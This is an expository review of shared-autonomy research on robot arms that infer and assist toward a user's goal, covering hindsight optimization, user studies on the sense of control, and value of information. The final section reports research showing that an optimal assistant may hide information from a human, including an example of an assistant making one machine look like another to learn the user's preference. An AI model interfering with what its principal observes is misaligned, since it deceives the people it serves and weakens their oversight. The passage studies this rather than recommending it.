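Fontaine and Nikolaidis found a failure of this kind when they stress-tested the published software. They used an algorithm that searches for the slowest runs across many different conditions, such as how far apart two bottles are and how badly a simulated user steers. Each search tried 10,000 scenarios. Predictably, the arm often went to the wrong bottle when the two were close together and the user steered erratically. But it also failed when one bottle stood closely behind the other and the user steered almost perfectly toward the far one. The arm stopped at the near bottle and stayed there until the 10-second limit.

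The researchers traced this to two causes. The lower cost near the first bottle concentrated the robot's belief on it, and when they removed that part of the cost function, the arm reached the correct bottle. The simulated user also pushed more gently as the gripper approached the next point on its path, so the assistance cancelled the push. A push at full strength would have freed the arm, so a real user could always reach the far bottle, but only by pushing hard against the assistance. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced the failures on a real arm with a joystick.

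Removing the lower cost altogether would make it harder for users to line up the gripper. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest making δ smaller when objects are close together, or allowing some probability that the person has changed goals, which would stop the belief from getting stuck.

### Whether help should fall as uncertainty rises

More than a decade after Javdani and colleagues' first paper, many systems still help less when the goal is uncertain. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), Fu, Xu and colleagues describe predict-then-blend as a common approach, and *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes helping toward the most likely goal as standard.

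Some newer systems calculate an average over the goals but give it little weight while they are uncertain. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, infer the goal from joystick motion and eye gaze. Their robot minimises a cost with two main terms for position:

H × (squared distance from where the user steers) + (1 − H) × (average squared distance to the objects)

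H is the entropy of the belief, scaled so that it is 1 when all objects are equally likely. The second term is then zero and the person gets no help, even if every object lies in the same direction. With two objects and a belief of 0.75 in one of them, H is 0.81, so the goals get a weight of 0.19.

The system still worked well. Twenty participants took an average of 4.4 seconds to pick up each item from a box with it, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two controllers that set the level of help by distance. But the system's belief took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% for one item, so hedging may have had time to help. Genua and colleagues did not compare their method with hindsight optimization.

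Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, go further and argue that the best level of assistance must fall as uncertainty rises. Their system, BRACE, blends the user's command with a motion from an expert program. The robot's share, γ, plays the same role as α in predict-then-blend, but a neural network sets it using the full belief and the surroundings. The researchers train this network together with the module that infers the goal. Let U_g(γ) be the usefulness of assistance level γ if the person wants g. The theorem has three stated assumptions:

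- Near the best level of assistance, U_g is a smooth curve with a definite peak.
- Extra assistance does not become less valuable as obstacles leave less room.
- A single parameter can make the belief more concentrated, and its entropy falls as the parameter rises.

The proof in the appendix also relies on an assumption the researchers call "Expert Efficiency", which is that a small increase in assistance is worth more for the person's real goal than on average over all the goals. Under these assumptions, the best γ is lower when the belief has higher entropy and higher when obstacles are more restrictive.

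The two-object example shows when the added assumption holds. From midway, a 10-centimetre move toward the left object gains 10 centimetres if the person wants that object and loses 10 if they want the other, so the average gain at even odds is zero. More help then brings a much larger gain for the real goal than on average, and it makes sense to help less. From 40 centimetres back, moving straight ahead gains 9.6 centimetres toward both objects. The gain for the real goal equals the average, so the strict inequality fails and the theorem gives no reason to help less. The proof also assumes that the best γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. If full help is best for every goal, γ stays at 1.

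So the theorem is compatible with full help at zero confidence. The best level of help falls with uncertainty when the goals call for different motions, but it need not fall when they call for the same one. BRACE's expert also matters because, in the cursor experiment, the researchers trained it to make progress toward the nearest goal, so it usually suggests a motion toward one object. Using less of that motion makes sense when the goal is unclear. Javdani and colleagues change the motion itself, which leaves less reason to reduce it.

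The proof is further limited to beliefs that become more concentrated on the person's real goal. The entropy is also low when a robot is confident about the wrong object, as with the two bottles in a line, and more assistance would then do harm.

Farhadi and colleagues also give a formula for regret, which they use to argue for planning with the whole belief. Let γ_g be the best level of assistance for goal g, and γ* the best compromise under the belief. Then

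E[U_g(γ_g) − U_g(γ*)] = ½ E[|U_g″| (γ_g − γ*)²]

E is the average over goals under the belief, and U_g″ measures how sharply usefulness curves around its peak. Suppose usefulness falls by the square of the distance from the best level, which is γ = 0.9 for one goal and γ = 0.3 for the other, and the belief in the first goal is 0.75. The best compromise is γ = 0.75, and its expected regret is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675. The regret would quadruple if the gap between the two best levels doubled, and would be zero if both goals had the same best level.

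This quantity is the loss compared with knowing the goal, although the researchers present it as the advantage over guessing a single goal. In the example, a robot that assumed the likelier goal would set γ to 0.9 and have an expected regret of 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09. The advantage of using the whole belief is therefore 0.0225, a third of what the formula gives. That advantage also grows with the square of the differences, so the general argument still holds.

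In the only experiment with live users, 12 people steered a cursor to targets on a screen. They succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 92.5% with the best competing method and 72.1% without help. The average time fell from 8.4 seconds without help to 3.3 seconds with BRACE. In another experiment, a simulated user controlled a simulated robot arm that had to put a cube into one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 74% and 68% for two other methods.

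In the most relevant comparison, Farhadi and colleagues used a simulated maze to test BRACE against versions that assumed the most likely goal was the correct one. BRACE improved success by 1.1% when uncertainty was low, 4.3% when it was high, and 13.1% in scenarios with many targets. This pattern supports using the whole belief over goals, as hindsight optimization does.

The experiments provide weaker evidence that a robot should start with little help. In the cursor task, γ averaged 0.28 at the start and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer, as the theorem predicts. But the training reward penalised assistance far from the targets and added a penalty proportional to γ², so BRACE would have learned to hold back early even if the theorem were false. The researchers used hindsight optimization as an expert in one robustness test but never as a competitor to BRACE, so their results do not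 show whether low early assistance works better than moving forward at full strength when all the targets lie ahead.

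## Three user studies of assistance under goal uncertainty

Javdani and colleagues ran three experiments on helping people before the system is confident of their goal. In two of them, participants steered a robot arm by joystick, and in the third they worked across a table from a robot with its own arms. Each experiment compared hindsight optimization, which hedges across the possible goals, with a system that helps only once it has a confident guess at the goal. Participants finished both joystick tasks sooner with hindsight optimization but felt less in control.

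### Grasping with two joysticks

Ten people with experience in robotics, all new to the system, picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. The right joystick moved the gripper horizontally, the left one moved it up and down, and a button closed it. Participants relied on the robot to rotate the gripper.

Each participant grasped every object once with hedging and once with blending, the predict-then-blend method of Dragan and Srinivasa. Blending's confidence was zero until the gripper came within a set distance of a grasp position, then rose linearly to one as the gripper moved closer. Javdani and colleagues did not explain either method, but participants could tell them apart immediately because only the hedging arm helped from the start.

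Hedging was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Participants felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007), although the researchers had expected them to prefer hedging, the faster method. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.90 out of 7 on average and hedging 4.10. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hedging), the average was 2.90. Neither preference result was significant, so with ten people they only hint at a preference for blending. One participant who had become faster with the hedging arm wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Others thought they might like it more with practice, but three recorded grasps per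 method were too few to test this.

### Eating with a two-axis joystick

The second task was harder and closer to daily life. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people, aged 19 to 59, to pick up food with a fork held by a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm. Participants used a two-axis joystick and a button that switched between three control modes. They said aloud which of three bites on the plate they wanted, so that the researchers could check whether they got it, and then lined the fork up above it. The robot did the spearing and serving by itself, and the researchers measured only the lining up.

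Each participant did five trials with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hedging and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. The researchers excluded one person who had not understood the instructions. The table compares hedging with the other methods, and "no clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Hedging vs direct control | Hedging vs blending | Hedging vs full autonomy |
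|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Time | shorter | shorter | longer |
| Mode switches | fewer | fewer | no clear difference |
| Joystick input | less | less | more |
| Felt control | lower | lower | higher |
| Liking | no clear difference | higher | no clear difference |
| Preference ranking | no clear difference | higher | no clear difference |

The improvement in success over blending was barely significant (p = 0.0498), but the improvement in time was much clearer (p < 0.001). Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with the hedging method. Hedging did not lead to significantly more mode switching than full autonomy, which allowed none.

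Blending did badly because its help came late. It lacked a confident guess 69% of the time, and on average it gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds, while participants using hedging finished in 18.5 seconds on average. Participants also had to do the hardest part of the task first, turning the fork to point downward, which took several mode switches. One said of the blending arm, "most of the hard work was done by me." Blending was not significantly better than direct control on success, time or mode switches.

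Some of the delay came from the researchers' measure of confidence, which was based on distance. It stayed at zero while the fork was far from the food, even if the person's pushes had already made the goal obvious. A blending system that used the pushes might have helped sooner. But turning the fork downward gives no evidence about which bite the person wants, so a robot that waits for a confident guess would still have left much of that work to the person.

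Participants here significantly preferred hedging to blending, whereas those in the grasping task had tended to prefer blending. Javdani and colleagues think people give up control more willingly when it spares them tedious rotations and mode switches. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different robot arms, and all participants in the first had experience with robots.

### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

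In the third experiment, the person and the robot acted separately instead of controlling the same arm. Four boxes stood in a row between them. The person tied a ribbon around each box, and HERB, a two-armed robot, stamped each one with a marker. They could not easily work on the same box at once, so HERB had to predict which box the person would choose and go to another. Hedging here means moving toward boxes the person is unlikely to need next.

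The researchers compared this with two other methods. A predict-then-act robot waited until it was 50% confident about the person's next box, chose a different one, and did not check again until it had stamped that box. A third robot stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two for not following directions. They left another five out of the distance measurements because of tracking errors.

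The experimenters counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. This never happened with the hedging robot. With the predict-then-act robot, the hands were that close 0.44% of the time, or about a quarter of a second per trial (p = 0.027). Participants waited an average of 0.46 seconds for the hedging robot and 1.62 seconds for the fixed-order one (p = 0.048). Both advantages are small in a task that took about a minute.

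The hedging robot was also slower. The whole task took 65.9 seconds with it, 60.6 with predict-then-act and 58.6 with the fixed order. People usually finished before the robot, so its speed determined the total. The other two robots used a more optimised motion planner, while the hedging robot replanned continually with a simpler method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

Participants' ratings depended on whether a collision had occurred, and the method had no further significant effect. Collisions occurred in 12 of 26 trials with the fixed order and 8 of 26 with predict-then-act. A robot that keeps watching can give way when the person reaches for an unexpected box, and people seem to care more about that than about waiting a second less.

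### When the arm pushes back

In the grasping study, participants who preferred blending often pushed against the hedging arm. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated how the robot would have moved if it had known the goal. The participant sometimes pushed against that motion too, so a better guess about the goal would not have removed the conflict. The robot was heading for the right object, but in a way the participant did not want. This participant still finished sooner with hedging than with blending.

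The feeding study exposed a more serious problem, which was that the camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrongly. When the person nudged the fork to the correct place, the hedging arm kept moving it back. Suppose the camera places a piece of food one centimetre too far to the right. The robot's list of three positions then omits the correct one. The robot can treat a small push to the left as evidence about which bite the person wants, but not as evidence that a listed position is wrong. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the listed positions, so further pushes cannot correct the list.

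Some participants placed the fork correctly anyway. Javdani and colleagues think this explains why hedging had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, although the difference was not significant. They suggest detecting such corrections and reducing the help. Later researchers built an arm that returns control to the user when no known goal fits.

Full autonomy was the fastest method, but many participants disliked it because they could not choose their food. One complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted." With three bites on the plate, a robot that doesn't know which one the person wants will pick it about one time in three. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike a robot that ignores their goal, but not how they would feel about one that asks for the goal and then does everything else.

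*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of robot autonomy. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, each controlling a robot in a simulated kitchen with brain signals, jaw clenches and, in two of the three conditions, eye movements. With full automation, they picked a food and a drink, and the robots fetched both. Participants generally preferred this to steering the robots or sending them from place to place. Full automation took 151 seconds on average, compared with 425 for the middle level, which the researchers call shared autonomy. But the brain-signal decoder was right only 59% of the time when choosing between two options, and a wrong choice could ruin the whole task. Ten of 15 pairs succeeded with full automation and 12 of 15 with shared autonomy, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants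 also tended to feel more agency with shared autonomy, though not significantly so (p = 0.065).

Douglas and colleagues' participants let the robots work out every step once they had chosen the meal. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 21 people, who rated imagined household robots. Their sense of agency fell most when a third party programmed or operated the robot. They felt high agency over a robot they had programmed themselves, even if it then acted alone. They wanted more control over riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. The respondents were 18 to 34 years old and did not use a robot in the study, so they may have misjudged how it would feel.

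### Feeling in control

People may also lose the feeling of control when the robot has the correct goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp a small can at five levels of assistance, from none to full. The robot was given the goal and moved in a straight line toward it, but only while the person was pushing the joystick. Participants' sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing the movement, fell as assistance rose.

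The researchers also found that participants rated their agency higher when their paths were longer and less efficient, with a correlation of 0.52. This mostly repeats the first result, because more assistance both straightens the path and lowers the ratings. The test treated 120 ratings from 24 people as independent, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is. In some high-assistance trials, participants took a nearly straight path and still rated their agency above neutral, so efficient help does not always feel like a loss of control.

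Participants then used a dial to set the assistance themselves. The average setting was close to the middle in 54% of trials, but the dial started there, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't change it during the trial. The extreme settings are more informative. Participants chose nearly full assistance in about 20% of trials and none in about 5%.

Collier and colleagues suggest measuring lost control by the angle between the person's push and the arm's actual motion. This angle could explain why hedging felt intrusive in the grasping study. Suppose the person pushes straight left to line up with the cup, and the robot adds unrequested forward motion at the same speed because every object lies ahead. The arm then moves diagonally, 45 degrees away from the push.

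The remote manipulation study by Genua and colleagues complicates this picture. Participants watched a robot through a camera and used a game controller to take three items out of a tote in a set order. The robot took more control as it became more certain of the target. The researchers compared it with two earlier methods:

- A proximity method knew the target in advance. It left the person in full control until the gripper came close, then finished the approach by itself.
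- A distance-weighted method helped toward all the objects at once, and gave more weight to nearer ones.

The new method was the fastest, and the gripper travelled 0.47 metres per item with it, compared with 0.84 for the proximity method and 2.37 for the distance-weighted one. Participants used 60% less joystick input with the new method than with the proximity method. The robot had 68% of the control on average with the new method and 23% with the proximity method, yet participants rated their own control about equally, at 5.65 and 5.80 out of 7.

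The distance-weighted method scored only 3.10 for control. The items lay close together, so it sometimes pulled the gripper toward the wrong one, and participants found it abrupt. Like hindsight optimization, it helps toward several goals, but it weights them by distance instead of by evidence about what the person wants. The original paper did not give all of the method's settings, so Genua and colleagues had to choose the missing ones, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. The study had no direct control condition, so it cannot show how much control people felt they lost compared with steering without assistance.

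Timing may be one reason the robot could take more control without participants noticing a loss. Genua and colleagues' robot leaves the first movements to the person, while Javdani and colleagues' arm moves before it has any evidence of the person's goal. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* varied how soon a robotic device reacted when an object began to slip from a prosthetic hand. Users felt more agency when the help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, about when they would have reacted themselves, than when it came sooner. Help that came later than their own reaction seemed to reduce agency again. If the same applies to steering an arm, hedging has a drawback that its designers did not account for, because the early movements that save the most effort are also the ones people least expect.

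Predictability also seems to matter. Some participants in the grasping study said the hedging arm made movements they had not expected. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) gave operators cues about what the robot intended to do, which reduced disagreement between the person and the robot. Ten participants preferred this version, and the two alternatives were preferred by only one participant each. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), assistance that adapted to the operator's emotional state preserved the sense of control, but participants were slightly less satisfied with it than with fixed assistance, which the paper attributes to its mild unpredictability early in the task.

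### Users with motor impairments

None of Javdani and colleagues' experiments specifically recruited people who need an assistive arm. Such users have more to gain from help, since steering may be tiring or impossible for them, but they also have more reason to value doing things themselves.

Earlier studies suggest that many users value being in control. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or with full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues found that users with mobility impairments tended to prefer robot-assisted feeding methods that took more effort and left them more control.

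In the 2025 kitchen study by Styler and colleagues, assistance greatly improved performance, but users' preferences were still split. The twelve power wheelchair users opened a cabinet within the five-minute limit in 39% of attempts with the joystick and in over 90% with assistance. Assistance also lowered median workload from 40 to 23 out of 100 in a drinking task and from 50 to 25 in a popcorn task. Some of those who preferred the joystick enjoyed mastering it and tried to beat the automatic system. Those who preferred assistance mentioned fatigue and repetitive tasks, and one said it would matter most on days when he was not feeling his best, so the same person might want different amounts of help on different days. Everyone used the assisted system first and had therefore practiced before trying the joystick, so the results may understate how much the assistance helped.

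Hagengruber, Quere and colleagues (2025), in *An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences*, divided the work between user and robot differently. Three people with severe muscle wasting used EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm. Two of them steered it through faint muscle signals, and a head switch let them change between the arm, the wheelchair and a tablet. The robot chose the most likely task from the arm's surroundings and restricted the arm to useful motions. For example, when a user poured water, the robot controlled the bottle's height and angle, while the user decided where around the mug to pour from. The user could stop or go backward at any point.

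After four or five practical sessions, two of the three users fetched a mug from a drawer, poured water and drank it, taking 9 minutes 20 seconds and 7 minutes 48 seconds. The third completed the pouring and drinking but could not attempt the full sequence because no qualified caregiver was available to move them into the wheelchair. The study shows that such an arrangement can work for people who cannot use a joystick, but with three users and no competing method, it cannot show that the arrangement works better than hedging.

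### A few goals and a hand-written cost

In the three studies by Javdani and colleagues, the possible goals were three objects, three bites and four boxes, and the robot knew the full list each time. The joystick tasks also suited hedging, because the objects all stood on a table in front of the arm and the bites all lay on one plate. If the objects had been on every side of the arm, it could have done little to help until the person showed where to go.

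The robot's hand-written cost function left out the effort of switching modes or rotating the fork, which the researchers later suggested adding. It also gave no weight to whether the user felt in control.

That last omission could change which method is best for a person. Suppose a task takes 28 seconds with direct control and 18 seconds with hedging, but for 8 of those 18 seconds the arm does something the person did not ask for. If the person minds a second of unrequested motion half as much as a second of extra time, hedging is equivalent to a 22-second task, and they would clearly prefer it. If they mind it twice as much, hedging is equivalent to a 34-second task, and they would prefer direct control. Preferences varied widely between people in all three experiments, and Javdani and colleagues concluded that the robot should learn what each user wants from its help, as well as which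 object they are reaching for.

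## Robots that act to find out the user's goal

Javdani and colleagues' robot arm never moves or asks a question to learn the user's goal, because hindsight optimization assumes the goal is about to become known anyway. A robot that plans actions to learn the goal has to work out how valuable that information is.

### What an answer is worth

Let b(g) be the probability that the user wants g, and C_g(a) the cost of action a if they do. A robot that has to act on its present belief picks the action with the lowest average cost. A robot that first learns the goal can pick the best action for that goal. The value of learning the goal is the difference between the two expected costs:

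VOI = min_a Σ_g b(g) C_g(a) − Σ_g b(g) min_a C_g(a)

This value is never negative, because the robot can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. It is zero when one action is best for every goal.

Suppose a robot must commit to one of two objects, with a penalty of 10 for choosing the wrong one and none for choosing the right one. If each object is equally likely to be the user's goal, the expected penalty is 5. Knowing the goal would reduce it to zero, so that information is worth 5. If the robot can ask a question that always reveals the goal but carries a penalty of 1, asking lowers the expected penalty by 4. Evidence that is right only three times in four would leave an expected penalty of 2.5, so it would be worth 2.5.

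The robot can now also wait, which has a cost of 0.5 and reveals nothing about the user's goal. Hindsight optimization adds each action's immediate cost to the cost of finishing with the goal known, which is zero here.

| Action | Score under hindsight optimization | Lowest cost the robot can really achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 1.5 (wait, then ask) |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Commit | 5 | 5 |

The robot waits, and because its belief has not changed, it repeats the same calculation and waits again, forever. After 20 waits, its total penalty equals the penalty for a wrong commitment. The optimal plan is to ask immediately. A robot using hindsight optimization never asks in this example, however uncertain it is, because it always assigns a penalty of 1 to asking and 0.5 to waiting.

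Steady joystick input usually hides this flaw. Suppose the user pushes the joystick during each wait, and three pushes in four point toward the correct object. The robot commits once the expected cost of a mistake is below 0.5, which requires a belief above 0.95. It reaches that belief when one object is three pushes ahead of the other, which takes 5.6 waits on average. The expected total cost, including the occasional wrong choice, is about 3.1. Asking would still have had a lower expected cost, but the robot no longer waits forever. If both objects lie ahead, the arm can also move toward them while it waits, which lowers the cost of waiting.

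Javdani and colleagues also see an advantage in the approximation, because the robot will not oppose the user just to learn something. The flaw matters more when the user's input is sparse or noisy, or would be the same for every goal.

### Putting the robot where input is informative

Some people with severe motor impairments use a sip-and-puff device, sipping or puffing air to control one motion at a time. This input provides very little information. *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) presents a robot that moves to a place, or switches to a control mode, where the user's next input should reveal more about the goal. In earlier work by Gopinath and Argall, the robot could change only the mode.

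Their measure is the mutual information between the user's next input φ and the goal g when the robot is in state s:

I(s) = Σ_g b(g) Σ_φ p(φ | g, s) log [p(φ | g, s) / p(φ | s)]

Here p(φ | g, s) is the probability of the input if the user wants g, and p(φ | s) is its average over the goals. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose a cup ahead to the left and a bottle ahead to the right are equally likely to be the user's goal. In a mode that only moves the robot forward and back, the user will move forward in either case, so the input provides 0 bits of information about the goal. In the left-right mode, the input of a user who never makes a mistake provides 1 bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If 95% of the user's inputs come out as intended, each provides 0.71 bits, and at 75% only 0.19. Gopinath and colleagues therefore measured how accurately each participant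 operated the device and included this in the model. They also subtracted the robot's average distance to the goals, weighted by its belief about which one the user wants, so that the robot would prefer informative states close to the likely goals.

The user and the robot took turns. During the user's turn, the robot updated its belief about the user's goal and blended in help toward the most likely one. The user ended the turn by giving no command for about two seconds. If the belief was still too uncertain, the robot moved to the most informative state in a small area around it; otherwise, it moved toward the inferred goal. The user could not interrupt the robot's turn.

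Nine people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated point robot to a position and angle, with three or four possible goals. In the comparison condition, the robot used its turns to move toward the most likely goal, or toward the average position of the goals that tied for most likely. When the robot instead moved to find out the user's goal, users switched modes less often (p < 0.01), and trials took fewer turns (p < 0.001) and less time (p < 0.05). The robot was also more confident when it was right about the goal, so it gave stronger help. Success rates were similar, at 93% and 90%.

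Users may have switched modes less often partly because the robot switched modes for them during its own turns. That help is useful, but it does not depend on learning the goal. Participants thought the disambiguating robot worked out their goal faster, but they rated the comparison robot as more effective at helping them move toward it. Perceived workload did not differ significantly. A sideways move may not look like help, even if it saves time later, and a user who cannot interrupt it has to trust that it has a purpose.

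A robot that acts only to gather information could move far from any goal. *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) presents a framework that weighs moves toward information-rich states against moves that make progress on the task.

A single move often both helps the user and gathers information about the goal. In the earlier hedging example, the directions to the cup and the bottle differ by 28 degrees at the start. Moving 20 centimetres straight ahead widens the difference to 53 degrees, which makes the user's next push easier to interpret. Hedging gathers information here even though the robot does not plan for it.

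The two aims conflict when one bottle stands directly behind another. Suppose the bottles are 20 and 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper, so a push straight ahead fits either one. If the arm first moves to a point 10 centimetres forward and 10 to the side, the directions to the bottles then differ by 27 degrees, but the detour adds 8.3 centimetres to the trip to the near bottle and 5.8 to the trip to the far one. The detour may be worth the extra distance, because Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that in this layout a hedging arm could get stuck at the near bottle.

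A robot can also prompt the user without moving its arm. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021), augmented reality shows the user which goals the robot estimates are likely, and a wristband signals when the robot needs more input. The user then decides whether and how to respond, and so keeps more control than when the robot makes a move the user can't interrupt.

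### When a joystick is informative, and when gaze is

People tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so an eye tracker might reveal their goal earlier than a joystick can. But an early prediction is useful only if it changes what the robot does. Aronson and Admoni (2022) argue in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* that joystick input tends to become informative when the robot needs the information.

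Suppose a user is steering a robot toward one of two goals. While both goals require the same motion, the robot can't infer the goal from the user's pushes, but it doesn't need to know the goal yet. Once the goals require different motions, a user who steers well pushes differently for each goal, which gives the robot the evidence it needs. Predicting the goal earlier helps only if the best motions already differ while the user's pushes are still the same for both goals.

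Aronson and Admoni proved a version of this for a robot that uses hindsight optimization and a noisily rational user with two possible goals. Let n be the number of possible actions, R_min the regret from the least harmful mistake and R_max that from the worst. Once R_min is large enough that the robot takes the best action whenever the user's push indicates it,

expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (n − 1))

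With four actions, R_min = 5 and R_max = 10, the bound is 0.2. If the losses from both kinds of mistake double, the bound falls to 0.003, because the chance of a wrong push shrinks exponentially while the loss from acting on one only doubles.

The result depends on users making fewer errors as the stakes rise, which the noisily rational model assumes. A user's tremor may not diminish when a mistake would be more serious, and then the expected regret can grow with the stakes.

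Aronson and Admoni focus on a different problem, which affects even a perfect user. A joystick with control modes prevents the user from making the best motion. To reach a cup ahead and to the left, the arm should move diagonally, but a user in forward mode can only push forward. The user would do the same for a cup on the right. If the robot knew the goal, it could already be moving sideways.

The researchers tested whether gaze could fill this gap by having 12 people grasp one of two cups with a robot arm. Participants worked from home because of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a joystick, an eye tracker and live video of the robot. The arm started midway between the cups, whose handles pointed in different directions. People usually began by moving the arm forward and tilting the gripper, which both cups required, while the sideways motion and the roll of the gripper depended on the goal.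 The robot inferred the goal from the joystick, from gaze or from both, and used hindsight optimization to assist.

When the robot used both gaze and joystick input, gaze revealed a goal within the first 20 seconds in 21 of 47 trials. Those trials were shorter than trials with the joystick alone (p < 0.008), and participants used the joystick for less of the time. The trials may have been shorter partly because people who looked at the cup early were also surer of what they were doing. But the robot's motion fits the researchers' explanation, because early gaze led to earlier help in the sideways direction, where the goals differed, and did not affect forward help.

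Across all trials, though, adding gaze did not significantly improve on the joystick alone. In 17 of the 47 trials, gaze never produced a prediction. Using gaze without joystick evidence was worse, and those trials took significantly longer than trials in either of the other conditions. People who knew the scene often did not need to look at the cup.

A wrong guess from gaze was also very hard to correct. If a participant glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved toward it. The participant then watched the gripper and that cup to avoid a collision, and the robot took this as further evidence that they wanted it. The arm's movement had produced evidence for the robot's own guess, much as it would if the robot treated the arm's path as evidence. One participant said it was "like trying to hold onto a slimy eel." Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for the initial guess and ignoring it as soon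 as the joystick input distinguishes the goals.

### Acting and learning in one plan

Detours, questions and eye trackers all have drawbacks, so an assistant needs to decide when more information is worth having. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that it should make this decision jointly with all its others. They contrast two designs. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single planner does both, and asking a question is one of its possible actions.

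On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and cannot answer questions. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot should make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie.

Suppose the crust takes 30 minutes, the filling and baking take another 50, and Alice will be home in 40. A robot that waits to find out what she wants before it starts will finish after 120 minutes, while one that makes the crust first will finish after 90. Her answer would not change what the robot does while it makes the crust, so it becomes valuable only when the robot has to choose a filling.

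The same reasoning limits which questions the robot asks. A module that only learns Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if Martians invaded, since that is one of her preferences. A planner that considers its future actions can postpone that question until an invasion looks likely. It can also learn from what Alice does in the kitchen and help during the same task. For example, if she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

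Alternating between the two modules, say with ten steps of learning and ten of acting, does not provide these benefits. The learning module still has no information about upcoming actions, and the acting module cannot plan around an answer that is expected later.

Hindsight optimization achieves part of this. It would make the crust, because every goal requires one, but it would not ask a question if waiting carried a smaller penalty. A planner that does both has to solve the full POMDP. Shah and colleagues describe what an optimal assistant would do, not how to build one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, makes some progress on learning to assist by giving the first provably efficient algorithms for repeated interactions in which the assistant sees only the human's actions.

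### Why an optimal assistant may hide something

So far, only the assistant has lacked information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistance games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the world. They prove that even an assistant that shares the human's goals perfectly may have to interfere with what the human observes.

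An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human strictly more information. Signal A is more informative than signal B if someone who doesn't know the true state of the world could produce B from A by discarding or scrambling parts of A.

In the researchers' main example, a person wants to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. The person asks for a list of available versions, but only some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones, but it can't say so and can only remove versions from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the three incompatible versions. In every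 optimal solution, the assistant hides something, even though showing the full list carries no penalty.

This does not contradict the classic theorem that information never has negative value, because the theorem is about a single decision-maker, who can ignore any extra observation. With two players, the assistant's choice of what to hide can itself convey information. Someone who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns from the short list which versions will work, whereas the full list would show only which versions are available.

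Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. They consider how much the human learns from an observation when the human knows how the assistant chooses what to show. Judged this way, filtering the list is not interference, because it provides new information. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at this level, which extends the theorem about a single decision-maker to two who cooperate. If the assistant's policy withholds something, the assistant can switch to a more informative one, and the human can ignore the extra information and act as before.

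There is also an optimal solution in which the assistant hides no individual facts if it knows nothing that the human does not, or if it can tell the human everything it knows instantly and without being misunderstood. Real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so the researchers expect the incentive to hide facts to remain even when an assistant can send text.

These results assume that the human responds optimally to the assistant. Suppose instead that a person choosing between two computers picks the one they like better, without trying to inform the assistant. Knowing whether they prefer machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary processors would help the assistant with later jobs, but both available machines are the ordinary kind. The assistant can learn the preference by making one look like the graphics kind and observing which one the person chooses.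 This is interference even when the assistant's policy is judged as a whole.

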